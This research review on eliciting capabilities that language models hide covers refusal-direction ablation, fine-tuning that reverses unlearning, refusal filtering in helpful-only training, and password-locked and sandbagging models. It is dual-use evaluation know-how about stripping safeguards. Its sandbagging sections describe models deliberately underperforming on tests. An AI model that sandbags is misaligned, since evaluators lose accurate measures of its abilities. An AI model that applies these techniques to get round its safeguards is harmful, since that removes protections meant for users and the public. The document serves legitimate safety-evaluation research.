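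Part of the variation comes from how the models are built. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each table's output, number by number, before adding it to the residual stream, and this can bring back some of the removed direction. In the two-dimensional example, doubling the second number turns (0.8, −0.6) into (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along r. Correcting for the rescaling lowered refusals in all four of these models, but in Gemma-4-31B it also lowered the average capability score by 21 points and the score on one programming test by 53 points.

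Counting refusals is imprecise. The software looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and for a typical edited model its count was 7 points above or below the judge's. Some replies that avoid refusing also don't contain what the user asked for. Of the replies from the larger edited models that the judge did not label as refusals, a second classifier rated about 75% as harmful. The rest presumably hedged, changed the subject or gave nothing useful.

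### What the edit costs

Deleting one dimension out of thousands is often nearly harmless. The 42 edited models in Young's main comparison changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points on average across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming. Dombrowski and colleagues also saw small losses in trivia quality in Llama models.

However, losses on individual tests can be larger than the average loss. OLMo-2-32B scored 13 points lower on one programming test after ARA. Arditi and colleagues had already found that ablation reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, but had little effect on other tests. A dangerous-capability test may rely on the skill that was damaged.

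It would help to have a warning sign that doesn't require running every test. Ablation tools commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the first word. They give harmless prompts to the original and edited models and compare the probabilities for the first word of the reply:

KL divergence = sum over all words of P × log(P ÷ Q)

P is the original model's probability for a word and Q is the edited model's. The measure is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. Young capped it when choosing which edited models to test, but among models within the cap, it had almost no correlation with the loss of capability (−0.03).

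A measure that covers the whole reply did better. The original model answers a harmless prompt, and the edited model computes the probability of each successive word in that answer. The teacher-forced divergence is the average drop in log probability from the original model to the edited one. It ranged from 0.004 to 0.279. At 0.279, the edited model gives each word, on geometric average, about 24% less probability than the original does.

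Drift from the original model had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in capability, so models that had drifted further generally lost more of it. Drift is an imperfect predictor because an edited model can start a solution with the same word as the original and go wrong ten steps later. It is good enough for rejecting a badly damaged model but can't replace a capability test.

Arithmetic seems particularly fragile. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared four tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but ran the full set of capability tests on only a few of those models. Scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, changed by +1.5 to −18.8 points depending on the tool and the model. The largest gain is about the size of the measurement error, but the largest loss is more than a quarter of the model's original score.

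Two of the tools, which compute their edit in a single pass, lowered scores by less than 0.3 points on average across three models, so ending refusals need not do much damage. According to Young, the damage occurs because a small disturbance has several chances to cause a wrong answer in a multi-step calculation. The same would apply to planning a cyberattack or troubleshooting a laboratory protocol.

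FitzGerald and colleagues measured an average relative loss of 2% when they tested the military model on other military tasks. Those tasks are questions with answers from official doctrine, which depend more on recall than on long reasoning. A small average can also hide a large loss on one task, so an evaluator should check the tasks closest to the capability in question one by one. FitzGerald and colleagues concluded that a military model with no refusals and the best possible accuracy would need deeper retraining.

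### Why reasoning models are harder

Most of the strongest models now write a chain of thought before they answer. Young switched this reasoning off, so the 2026 comparison's finding of modest losses may not hold when it is on.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, left it on. They tested four open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. Ablation still ended most refusals. On 487 held-out prompts, the refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-20b and from 60.0% to 7.5% for Qwen3-8B.

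However, this edit reduced performance more. On competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of hard reasoning puzzles, the edited models did worse in all but two comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of their original score. A model that originally scored 60%, for example, would drop to between 57% and 42%. With a 30% loss, an evaluator might well miss a dangerous capability altogether.

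This seems to be difficult because a reasoning model can refuse at more than one point. An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes the first word of its reply, so the end of the prompt is the natural place to look for the decision. A reasoning model can decide there, partway through its chain of thought, or as it moves on to the final answer.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether models decide whether to comply before they begin reasoning. They had each model write several chains of thought for the same prompt, then several final answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers that shared only the prompt, which would not happen if the models had already decided before reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, the typical spread in compliance scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.045 to 0.003 once the chain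 was fixed.

Whether a model refuses can depend on small details in how its reasoning begins. One prompt asked for lessons in identity theft. When a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs) began by treating the request as its own question to work out, it complied almost every time in 15 attempts. When it began by remarking that someone was asking about identity theft, it refused every time. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome developed more gradually over the chain of thought.

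The researchers then computed two refusal directions for each model, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the chain of thought. This time they contrasted prompts the model refused with prompts it answered. The two directions had low similarity, which suggests that several directions contribute to refusal and that removing one may leave most of another in place.

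Removing one refusal direction can leave most of another in place. In the two-dimensional example, r = (0.6, 0.8), and a second refusal direction s = (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6 with r. Removing r from s leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8, so 80% of the second direction's length remains. If the similarity were 0.2, 98% would remain.

The more effective direction also varied by model. On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, removing the chain-of-thought direction raised the distilled Llama model's average compliance score to 0.89, compared with only 0.29 for the end-of-prompt direction. In the distilled Qwen model, the end-of-prompt direction did slightly better. In gpt-oss-20b, removing the end-of-prompt direction left 40% of the outputs unfinished, up from 2% before the edit, and some of them were stuck in loops or gibberish. An evaluator would have to attribute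 those failures to the edit rather than the model.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because activations at the end of a prompt differ in many ways from those in the middle of an argument, and two directions that look different might feed the same later mechanism. Joad and colleagues found something similar in ordinary models, where pushing along quite different directions produced much the same refusals. Either way, the practical advice for an evaluator is to try directions from both places and test the edited model with its reasoning on.

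### When the model answers but still withholds

Even if the edit stops the model from ever refusing, the model may still not give the answer it was refusing to give, as a case from political censorship shows.

Alibaba's Qwen models avoid criticising the Chinese government. They refuse some questions on sensitive subjects and answer others in a way that follows the Communist Party's line and plays down human rights concerns. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* compares how Qwen3.5-35B-A3B responds to such questions with and without its refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of questions in each category, with refusals calculated as total censorship minus slanted answers.

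| Model | Reasoning | Refused | Slanted answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | On | 21.0 | 72.5 | 6.5 |
| Ablated | On | 0.0 | 96.5 | 3.5 |
| Original | Off | 20.0 | 79.5 | 0.5 |
| Ablated | Off | 0.0 | 91.5 | 8.5 |

With reasoning on, ablation removed every refusal, but the share of questions that got a straight answer fell slightly, from 6.5% to 3.5%. In effect, slanted answers replaced the refusals, so an evaluator who looked only at the refusal rate would have reported complete success.

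The same researchers also reduced censorship in Qwen models, including this one, by applying anti-refusal training. The plain version of this training contained nothing about censorship. The trained models refused fewer of the sensitive questions, and in some cases they gave fewer slanted answers too, even in Chinese, but some slant remained.

Qwen probably learned two separate habits, refusing and giving the official line, which differ inside the model as well as in the text. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it wouldn't capture the second habit. Fine-tuning can change far more of the model, and rewarding direct answers to awkward requests may discourage evasion as well as refusal. Nobody has shown that this is the mechanism, but the result suggests that the models could already produce the less slanted answers, since the training didn't supply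 them.

Young summarises other studies that fit the same pattern. Ju-Chun Ko (2026) found that ablation ended refusals about Taiwan but left a bias that depended on the script the question was written in. When David and Gervais (2026) removed a single direction from models for security work, the rate of unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

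In the second result, the models may never have had much more skill to show, or something other than refusal may have been holding it back. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) found that ablated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their size limited how well they succeeded, which looks more like a real lack of ability. The refusal rate is low in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

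The same thing could happen on a biology test. A developer might train a model to refuse openly hazardous questions and to answer borderline ones vaguely, or with a safe but wrong substitute. After ablation the model would refuse nothing, but its score would still be too low. Russinovich (2026), in another study that Young describes, built a defence on this principle, in which an attacker can remove the refusals but the model then gives false answers to most hazardous requests. An evaluator who didn't know about the defence would conclude that the model was answering freely and was bad at biology.

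A low score after ablation is weak evidence that a capability is missing, even if the model has stopped refusing. The evidence is somewhat stronger if anti-refusal training produces the same score, because that training can change habits that ablation doesn't affect. If the trained model does clearly better on questions its training didn't cover, ablation probably left something suppressed. Ablation can also miss capabilities suppressed by unlearning, because although subtracting a direction can sometimes restore answers, the refusal direction isn't necessarily the right one to subtract.

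## Fine-tuning on ordinary text and instructions

An unlearned model may respond to a virology question with a wrong multiple-choice answer or nonsense instead of refusing, so training it to comply might not change its score. Several research teams have still recovered hidden knowledge by briefly fine-tuning such models on harmless material. This seems to work better when the material is closer to the hidden subject, and the best-known results used material that was closer than their summaries suggest.

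### Why harmless training can bring knowledge back

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied whether fine-tuning gives a model new capabilities or only adjusts existing ones. They found that it rarely altered the underlying capabilities. Models typically learned a minimal transformation on top of them, which the researchers call a "wrapper", that made the capabilities seem to have changed. When further fine-tuned on a task where a wrapped capability was relevant, the models began to use it again within a few training steps.

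Unlearning is usually a short round of fine-tuning, so it may leave a wrapper of the same kind. In a simplified picture, the wrapper multiplies everything the model knows about viruses by 0.1 before it can affect the answer. Raising this multiplier makes any passage that draws on some of that knowledge easier to predict, so training on the passage pushes the multiplier back towards 1. This also restores facts the passage never mentions, because the same multiplier applies to them. Training on a passage about medieval castles, which doesn't draw on the knowledge, shouldn't consistently push the multiplier either way, although it may change it by accident while adjusting other weights.

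If this account is right, a few examples from a neighbouring subject should restore much of the suppressed capability, and text from distant subjects should do so less reliably. However, Jain and colleagues warn that a developer can unintentionally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task.

### Three ways of hiding the same biology

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to recover biology knowledge from three altered versions of Zephyr-7B, two that had undergone unlearning and one trained to refuse. The original Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, scores 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

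RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, retrains a few early layers of the model. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations towards a fixed vector of random noise. On ordinary text, it keeps them close to their original values:

loss = (distance from the noise vector on hazardous text)² + α × (distance from the original activations on ordinary text)²

The number α sets the weight of the second goal. The resulting model reacts to particular words. In one test question, the fragment "vir" in "virulence" triggered the noise, which distorted the activations for the rest of the question. When the researchers asked the model how to protect themselves from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, misspelled "sanitizer", and soon broke down into meaningless phrases.

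NPO, or negative preference optimisation, makes the correct answers to hazardous questions less probable. Apart from a constant factor, its loss is:

loss = −log σ(−β × log(new probability ÷ old probability))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss flattens as the answer becomes improbable, which is meant to slow training before it ruins the model. Training still ruined the model in early trials, so Łucki and colleagues added a second term that rewards correct answers on material they wanted the model to retain.

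DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is a standard way to train on pairs of replies. For each hazardous question, the preferred reply was one of 80 stock refusals and the other was the correct answer:

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the refusal − log-ratio of the correct answer))

Each log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's new probability to its old one. Training therefore makes the refusal more likely relative to the correct answer.

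The three versions scored 29.9% (RMU), 29.5% (NPO) and 27.9% (DPO), not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The DPO version probably scored so low because its training used multiple-choice biology questions and so made the correct letters less probable. Refusing alone should not lower the score, because the test compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D. Dombrowski and colleagues scored Llama models in the same way and found that the models' safeguards had not lowered their biology scores.

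This kind of suppression can be very shallow. One trial DPO model, trained only on questions in the chat format, scored 28.7% with that format and 46.8% without it. Łucki and colleagues then trained their final models on a mixture of questions with and without it. Evaluators should test a model both ways before training anything, since the check is easy to run.

### What a few examples restored

The researchers fine-tuned the three models on between 5 and 1,000 examples from different sources, including the "forget" set of hazardous biology papers that unlearning targets and the "retain" set of material it should preserve. They trained an adapter on one example at a time and made three passes through the examples, so ten examples meant only 30 updates.

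They also tried removing directions from the activations. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores in per cent, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

| Treatment | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Ten retain examples | 61.6 (0.92) | 52.7 (0.66) | 57.0 (0.80) |
| Five forget examples | 62.4 (0.94) | 47.4 (0.51) | 57.3 (0.81) |
| Directions removed, with the original model's help | 64.7 (1.01) | 45.1 (0.45) | 50.7 (0.62) |
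| Directions removed, using the altered model and WikiText | 52.5 (0.66) | 49.4 (0.57) | 47.8 (0.55) |

For RMU, fine-tuning on ten retain examples closed 31.7 points (92%) of a 34.5-point gap. Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell by less than two points. With 1,000 retain examples, all three models recovered fully.

Most of this biology knowledge must have been in the models already, because ten examples can't have taught them so much. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so a rise of 31.7 points means about 400 more correct answers. The RMU model's ten examples were extracts of at most 1,024 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), which is far too little text to contain the answers to 400 questions.

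The thousand-example result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, even though the scores were higher. Training took about 3,000 updates, so some of the rise could be new learning.

The NPO and DPO results may be slightly inflated, because those models trained on multiple-choice questions written by another language model. They could have learned to spot the correct option from its wording, which O'Brien and colleagues showed is often possible on WMDP-Bio. The RMU model trained on plain text, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to it.

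An experiment without any training also supports the RMU result. Łucki and colleagues inserted spaces and stray symbols into the test questions where the noise began in the model's activations. On these garbled questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original Zephyr. Garbling the questions could not have restored erased knowledge, so the model must have retained the biology.

Multiple-choice scores and readable answers did not always return together. Some optimised strings of text, placed before the question, made the RMU model fluent again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Other strings restored high multiple-choice scores, but the model still wrote poorly. An evaluator who judges success by whether the model sounds normal could stop too early.

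### How unrelated the examples were

Łucki and colleagues describe their ten examples as unrelated to the hazardous knowledge. This is fair in that the examples shouldn't teach that knowledge, since the retain set they come from excludes the hazardous papers. But the retain set consists of other biology papers, and one article they use as a sample covers drug treatments for hairy cell leukaemia.

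For a biology test, training on these papers therefore belongs in the debatable category of neighbouring science and is not a domain-agnostic method. For the NPO and DPO models, the researchers had also turned the papers into four-option biology questions with answers, in the same layout as the test. An evaluator who did this would be training the model on questions very like those in the test.

The researchers also trained the models on WikiText, which is a fairer test of whether unrelated text reverses unlearning. For NPO and DPO, they also turned its articles into multiple-choice questions. However, the scores they quote to show that unrelated examples reverse unlearning come from training on biology papers. The 92% recovery is good evidence that RMU hides knowledge, but it doesn't show how much an evaluator could recover by training on Wikipedia articles.

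Removing directions also depended on data from the target domain. For the best RMU result, the researchers compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous biology questions and computed a separate direction for each layer. An outside evaluator would rarely have the original model. The version in the last row of the table uses only the unlearned model, comparing its activations on hazardous questions with those on WikiText, but it still needs the hazardous questions.

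This matters less than it does for training, because subtracting a direction doesn't teach the model anything. An evaluator with a virology test could compute directions from its questions without using the answers, although the method would then no longer be strictly domain-agnostic. Subtracting directions also has side effects. With directions computed from the original model, the NPO version's MMLU score fell from 52.1% to 45.6%.

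### Training on encyclopedia text

Che and colleagues fine-tuned many more models on WikiText, 65 in all. They made 64 of them by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving eight checkpoints for each method, and the other was a published model. In separate runs, they fine-tuned the models on hazardous or general biology papers. Their list of settings gives 400 passages and 50 steps for the WikiText run, but elsewhere they say that all the fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer.

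For six of the eight methods, a single update on a batch of 64 extracts from general biology papers raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points. A model can't learn a subject in one update, so this is even stronger evidence than the result from Łucki and colleagues that the methods suppressed knowledge rather than removing it. For every method that had left the model generally useful, the best fine-tuning run restored more than 30 points. Fine-tuning was less effective against TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. Only one of nine runs restored more than 10 points, but TAR's models wrote badly.

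Che and colleagues compared which of the 65 models each treatment unlocked. Training on WikiText unlocked a similar set of models to deleting unimportant weights and searching for better prompts, while training on biology papers followed a separate pattern. The models that improved most after WikiText training also tended to be vulnerable to hostile prompts, including a private set of attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Improvement after WikiText training is therefore a useful warning sign of that vulnerability, although most of the 65 models are successive snapshots of the same eight training runs, so they aren't 65 independent cases.

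Che and colleagues instead trained on biology papers to estimate cautiously what prompts could extract from a model. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of biology training did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. Against a suppression method called representation rerouting, the best prompt attack raised the score only from 26% to 28%, while the best change to weights or activations raised it to 66%.

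WikiText may be a poor choice for undoing this kind of suppression. Che and colleagues had used it as their retain set, and so had the developers of the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested. Both groups had therefore tried to preserve their models' handling of WikiText during unlearning. If they succeeded, the models would already predict its articles about as well as before, and further training on them would have little damage to repair.

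That can't be a complete explanation, because the NPO and DPO models were also trained on general biology questions during suppression, and fine-tuning on ten more still restored much of the lost knowledge. Suppression may spill over into neighbouring subjects, even when training includes data meant to protect them, and less into distant ones. Nobody has separated the two effects. Doing so would require unlearning models with different retain sets, then fine-tuning each model on each of those sets in turn.

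An evaluator usually doesn't know which texts a developer protected, so they would do better to try several kinds of ordinary text than to rely on WikiText. A clear rise in score after training on any of them is good evidence of suppression. A model whose score stays at 27% may still have the knowledge, and might show it after one update on general biology.

### Whether harmless data weakens refusals

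Ordinary chat models are trained to refuse many kinds of harmful requests, and harmless training can sometimes weaken these refusals too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on benign datasets compromised the safety training of chat models, even when the user did not intend this. They also jailbroke GPT-3.5 with only ten deliberately harmful examples.

One likely reason is that almost all the examples in a harmless instruction dataset show compliance. Training on them teaches the model to start doing what the user asked, and this may partly carry over to requests it used to refuse.

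More recent results differ on how large the effect is. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, measured it with StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 after training on harmful material. In the models they tested, benign data raised harmfulness with little loss of general ability, but clearly by less than harmful data did.

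*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports a contrary result from a control experiment. The researchers repeated their supervised training with the same amount of benign data in place of the compliance examples, and the models still complied with few harmful requests.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Hossain and colleagues were looking for the worst case. For each model and type of training, they tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. Among the combinations that lowered the score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, they reported the one that produced the most harmful replies. Choosing the highest of 40 results can itself raise the reported figure. If the results differed only by random noise, the highest would typically be about two standard deviations above the average. The control experiment measured the effect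 of a matched amount of benign data in an existing training recipe, which is closer to what an evaluator would see after fine-tuning a model once.

The training settings may also have a real effect. Harmless examples don't directly train the model on harmful requests, so any loss of refusals comes from changes to weights that both kinds of request share. Larger or longer updates would change those weights more, and a search over settings would find such updates. They can also damage the model so much that it is of no use for measuring a dangerous capability. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost ability and searched only for the most harmful replies, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

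The studies also used different models. Most models in *TAMPERBENCH* had 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the helpful-only study used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen models of 30 billion parameters or more. Newer safety training may better withstand harmless fine-tuning, but the published comparisons vary too many things at once to show this.

"Benign data" covers very different material, including mathematics and programming problems. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models trained on such problems can override their own safeguards in their chain of thought. For instance, a model may assume that the user has a legitimate purpose and then help with a harmful request. This kind of training could suit an evaluator, because mathematics problems contain no virology and practice at reasoning is unlikely to make the model worse at planning. But it gives much less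 control over refusals than training that targets them directly.

Harmless data is a poor first choice for an evaluator whose model refuses, because training on examples of compliance with harmful requests on other subjects targets the refusals directly.

### Leaving refusals out of the data

Harmless public datasets also contain refusals, so a model that trains on them may learn to refuse. Ko and colleagues built their helpful-only model with Refusal-Avoidant Instruction Learning (RAIL), a method that filters those refusals out. They measured how much each part of the method contributes by training models with different parts left out.

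The table gives the average refusal rate on the four tests. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on conversations, and the second is DPO on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Conversations | Answer pairs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 71.0% |
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 53.0% |
| Filtered | None | 28.8% |
| Filtered | Unfiltered | 29.7% |
| Filtered | Filtered | 17.8% |
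| Filtered | Filtered, plus pairs with a refusal as the worse answer | 15.1% |

Filtering the conversations accounts for most of the improvement, cutting the refusal rate from 71.0% to 28.8% before any second stage. The pairs with added refusals, which another language model had to write, lowered the rate by less than three points, so an evaluator short of time could skip them.

The second row helps to explain why harmless data affects refusals so unpredictably. Unfiltered answer pairs lowered the refusal rate by 18 points, although nobody had designed them to. In this public dataset, only the worse answer was a refusal in 10,383 pairs, and only the better answer was a refusal in 4,398. On balance, the pairs taught the model not to refuse. The unfiltered conversations contained many refusals and taught it to refuse. Because ordinary-looking datasets can have opposite effects, an evaluator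 should count the refusals in a dataset before training on it.

The filtering did little harm to general ability. The finished model scored 63.5% on MMLU, compared with 63.6% for the model trained on unfiltered data. It scored 66% compared with 63% on school mathematics, and 48% compared with 49% on a test of following instructions.

OpenAI built its helpful-only GPT-4o in a similar way. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the company removed safety-related requests and refusals from the training data, then trained the model against a reward model that favoured answering every query. 7% of this model's answers counted as misaligned, and they came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. It showed no general misalignment before further training, unlike Jinx, whose developers started from a finished chat model. Two examples aren't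 enough to show that filtering is safer, particularly as the models differ in size and origin.

Ko and colleagues also found such models useful as judges. They collected 196 pairs of answers in which the harmful answer was more helpful than the safe one, and asked models to choose the more helpful. Their helpful-only model chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the model trained on unfiltered data and 19% for the ordinary GPT-4o. Random choice would score 50%, so the other two models were marking harmful answers down even though they were asked only about helpfulness. An ordinary chat model used to grade dangerous answers could likewise give competent ones low marks, making the tested model look less capable than it is.

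### Refusals that were there before safety training

Even with every possible addition, the filtered model refused 15% of the prompts. This behavior may come from refusals that the filter missed or from the base model.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the harm rather than failing to follow instructions.

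Chat training seems to have strengthened an existing refusal mechanism in two of the models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Subtracting the refusal direction nearly ended the base models' refusals, and the direction from the chat version worked in the base version.

These two models came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have included its refusals from the web. Developers also increasingly filter pretraining text or add synthetic instructions to it, which makes the term "base model" less exact. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose web text predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests. A further check in the comments on the post found that Pythia 12B, another early model, refused 13% of the requests with a plain prompt and all of them when the prompt described a conversation with a helpful and polite assistant. Models can apparently learn from ordinary text that assistants refuse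 some requests.

The early models often refused in ways that could mislead an evaluator. LLaMA 1 sometimes replied that it did not understand or could not help, rather than objecting to the request. Kissane and colleagues call these replies "incompetent refusals". Subtracting the refusal direction did not work on this base model, perhaps because such replies depend on a different direction. LLaMA 1 was also a weak model that sometimes just repeated the question, so it is hard to tell which of its claims of inability were true.

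These habits can persist through ordinary instruction training. The helpful-only study trained several base models only on harmless mathematics conversations. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects, as an evaluator would want from domain-agnostic data, but some of them often refused harmful requests even though the training data contained no refusals. Adding compliance examples deals with the refusals, but in that study it often caused more emergent misalignment in base models than in finished chat models. A helpful-only model built from a base model therefore needs the same checks for refusals and misalignment as a retrained chat model.

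## Models that underperform on evaluations

A sandbagging model deliberately answers badly, for example by picking the wrong option on a biology test or writing a program with a bug, and the result looks like an honest mistake. Anti-refusal training and refusal-direction ablation target the difference between refusing and complying, so they may not help with a model that already complies. Anti-refusal training can even increase sandbagging, as it did in the helpful-only version of Opus 4.5.

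Training on other tasks has worked better. It restored much of the hidden ability in models that underperformed on all kinds of tasks, but not in a model that underperformed on only one kind. Narrow underperformance seems more likely in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a developer who wanted to hide a model's skill at virology would have little reason to make it worse at programming too.

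### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues made their password-locked models by training on two kinds of example. When the password stands before and after a problem, the model learns to reproduce a strong model's answer. When the password is missing, it learns to reproduce the answer of a much weaker model:

training set = (problem → weak answer) + (password + problem + password → strong answer)

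The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four fifths of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, which taught the model to respond only to the right one. The researchers then tried to restore the locked models' full score without the password.

They did this for four tasks, with different problems for locking, unlocking and testing.

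| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Source of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers from the test |

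The trigger can be the form of a problem instead of a password. One model gave strong answers to mathematics problems in English and weak answers to problems in Spanish with plainer notation. A few good solutions in Spanish unlocked it, although it had never seen a correct solution in that form during locking. A sandbagging model might similarly underperform when a prompt looks like a test.

### How few demonstrations are enough

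On the three tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration, repeated hundreds of times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. Repeating one worked solution can't teach a model competition mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability.

Restoring performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that fewer are needed when the examples are complete solutions, because a solution holds more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. Nearly every line of a good program differs from what the weak model would have written, so training on it discourages imitation of the weak model. A model can learn that the answer to one multiple-choice question is C without changing how it answers any other. WMDP-Bio is also multiple-choice, so an evaluator who trains a model on a handful of its answers and sees no change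 has learned little about whether the model is underperforming.

The choice of demonstrations also limits how much of a model's ability can be recovered. On the program-explanation task, training the locked model on GPT-4's explanations didn't restore its full score, however many were used. The model had gained its full ability through reinforcement learning that went beyond those explanations, and it couldn't imitate them well. Training on the strong model's own explanations instead brought the score very close to the full level.

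Newer and larger models are just as easy to unlock by training on the locked task. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the gap in each model.

### Training on one subject to unlock another

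An evaluator who has no biology examples needs a model's training on other subjects to carry over to biology. Greenblatt and colleagues divided the mathematics problems by topic and by difficulty, and the MMLU questions into four groups: science and engineering, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else. They also locked one model on both programming and mathematics. They fine-tuned each locked model on 512 good demonstrations from one group and tested it on the others.

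In mathematics, training on one group fully unlocked the rest. In the other experiments, training on one group usually gave about as high a score as training on a mixture of all the groups, although on MMLU this depended on the subject. The biology group includes virology, so this comes close to the evaluator's situation, except that the training questions had the same format as the test.

One might expect a separate password for each subject to prevent this. The researchers tried it, and training on one subject still unlocked the others about as well, even with few demonstrations. Their interpretation is that a model represents giving the right answer in general more prominently than giving the right answer in biology. (The separate passwords also produced weaker locks, with higher scores when the password was missing and lower scores when it was present, so this is a slightly less clean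 test.)

The researchers also left one subject out of the locking. The model underperformed on that subject too, and unlocking it with demonstrations from that subject took about as many as before. A model can therefore underperform on subjects where nobody trained it to. This makes ordinary evaluations less accurate, but it also means that narrow training can produce a fairly general habit, which is the kind that demonstrations from other subjects can undo.

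### Models locked from the start

All these models learned their skills before the lock was added. Jain and colleagues had found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin wrapper over existing abilities, so the locks might have been unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this possibility with very small models that they could train from scratch.

Each problem gives four digits and names some of 32 functions to apply to them. For example, the model might have to apply function 3 to 1 6 1 8, which gives 0 9 0 7, and then function 5 to the result, which gives 0 0 7 9. Without the password, a locked model is supposed to treat half of the functions as if they did nothing.

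Some models learned all 32 functions before fine-tuning added the lock. Others were trained on the locked examples from the beginning and took two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. A likely reason is that the fine-tuned models had already used every function without a password, so unlocking only had to restore that behaviour. The models locked from scratch had never done so, and their weak behaviour had developed together with the skill. More locking data also made the fine-tuned models harder to unlock, which fits this explanation.

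A small number of demonstrations still unlocked every model. But the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was artificial, so the factor of two to four may not hold for a large model that learns to sandbag during pretraining.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tried elicitation under conditions closer to a real evaluation. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team had to find out which models sandbagged and on which tests, without knowing the passwords or how the red team had trained the models. At first the blue team could only prompt the models and study their activations. In a second phase, it could also train them.

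Both sandbagging models came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One, Cedar, performs like a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks unless it gets its password. The other, Oak, underperforms only on capture-the-flag challenges, which are standard hacking exercises in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text.

The five tests covered reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), programming (BigCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), 78 capture-the-flag challenges and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent.

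The blue team tried sixteen system prompts, including appeals to try harder, a prayer for wisdom and a psalm, but the results were mostly misleading. Cedar gained less from the prompts than two of the honest models did. Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by 8 points, but honest models sometimes gained as much from irrelevant text.

After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt the sandbagging more than the skill. This method needs no training data, so it would be very useful to an evaluator if it worked. On tasks where the models were sandbagging, the best score at any noise level averaged 1.09 times the score without noise, compared with 1.04 times on tasks where they were performing normally. In Le and colleagues' eleven models, noise recovered at most 3% of the gap.

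### Training against refusals

In the second phase, the blue team applied anti-refusal training, using about 4,000 examples and three learning rates. Refusals quickly fell to nearly zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak improved on the tests, and most scores dropped. The researchers tried other settings after the game, and those didn't produce a significant gain either.

The damage was worst on the hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe, where the model has to use tools. The blue team tried to prevent it by mixing in transcripts from the unaltered model, but dropped the idea when the same recipe improved an honest reference model by 9%. They later mixed in ordinary chat replies, which made no noticeable difference. Demonstrations of tool use might have protected the skill better, but they could also have raised the scores of honest models.

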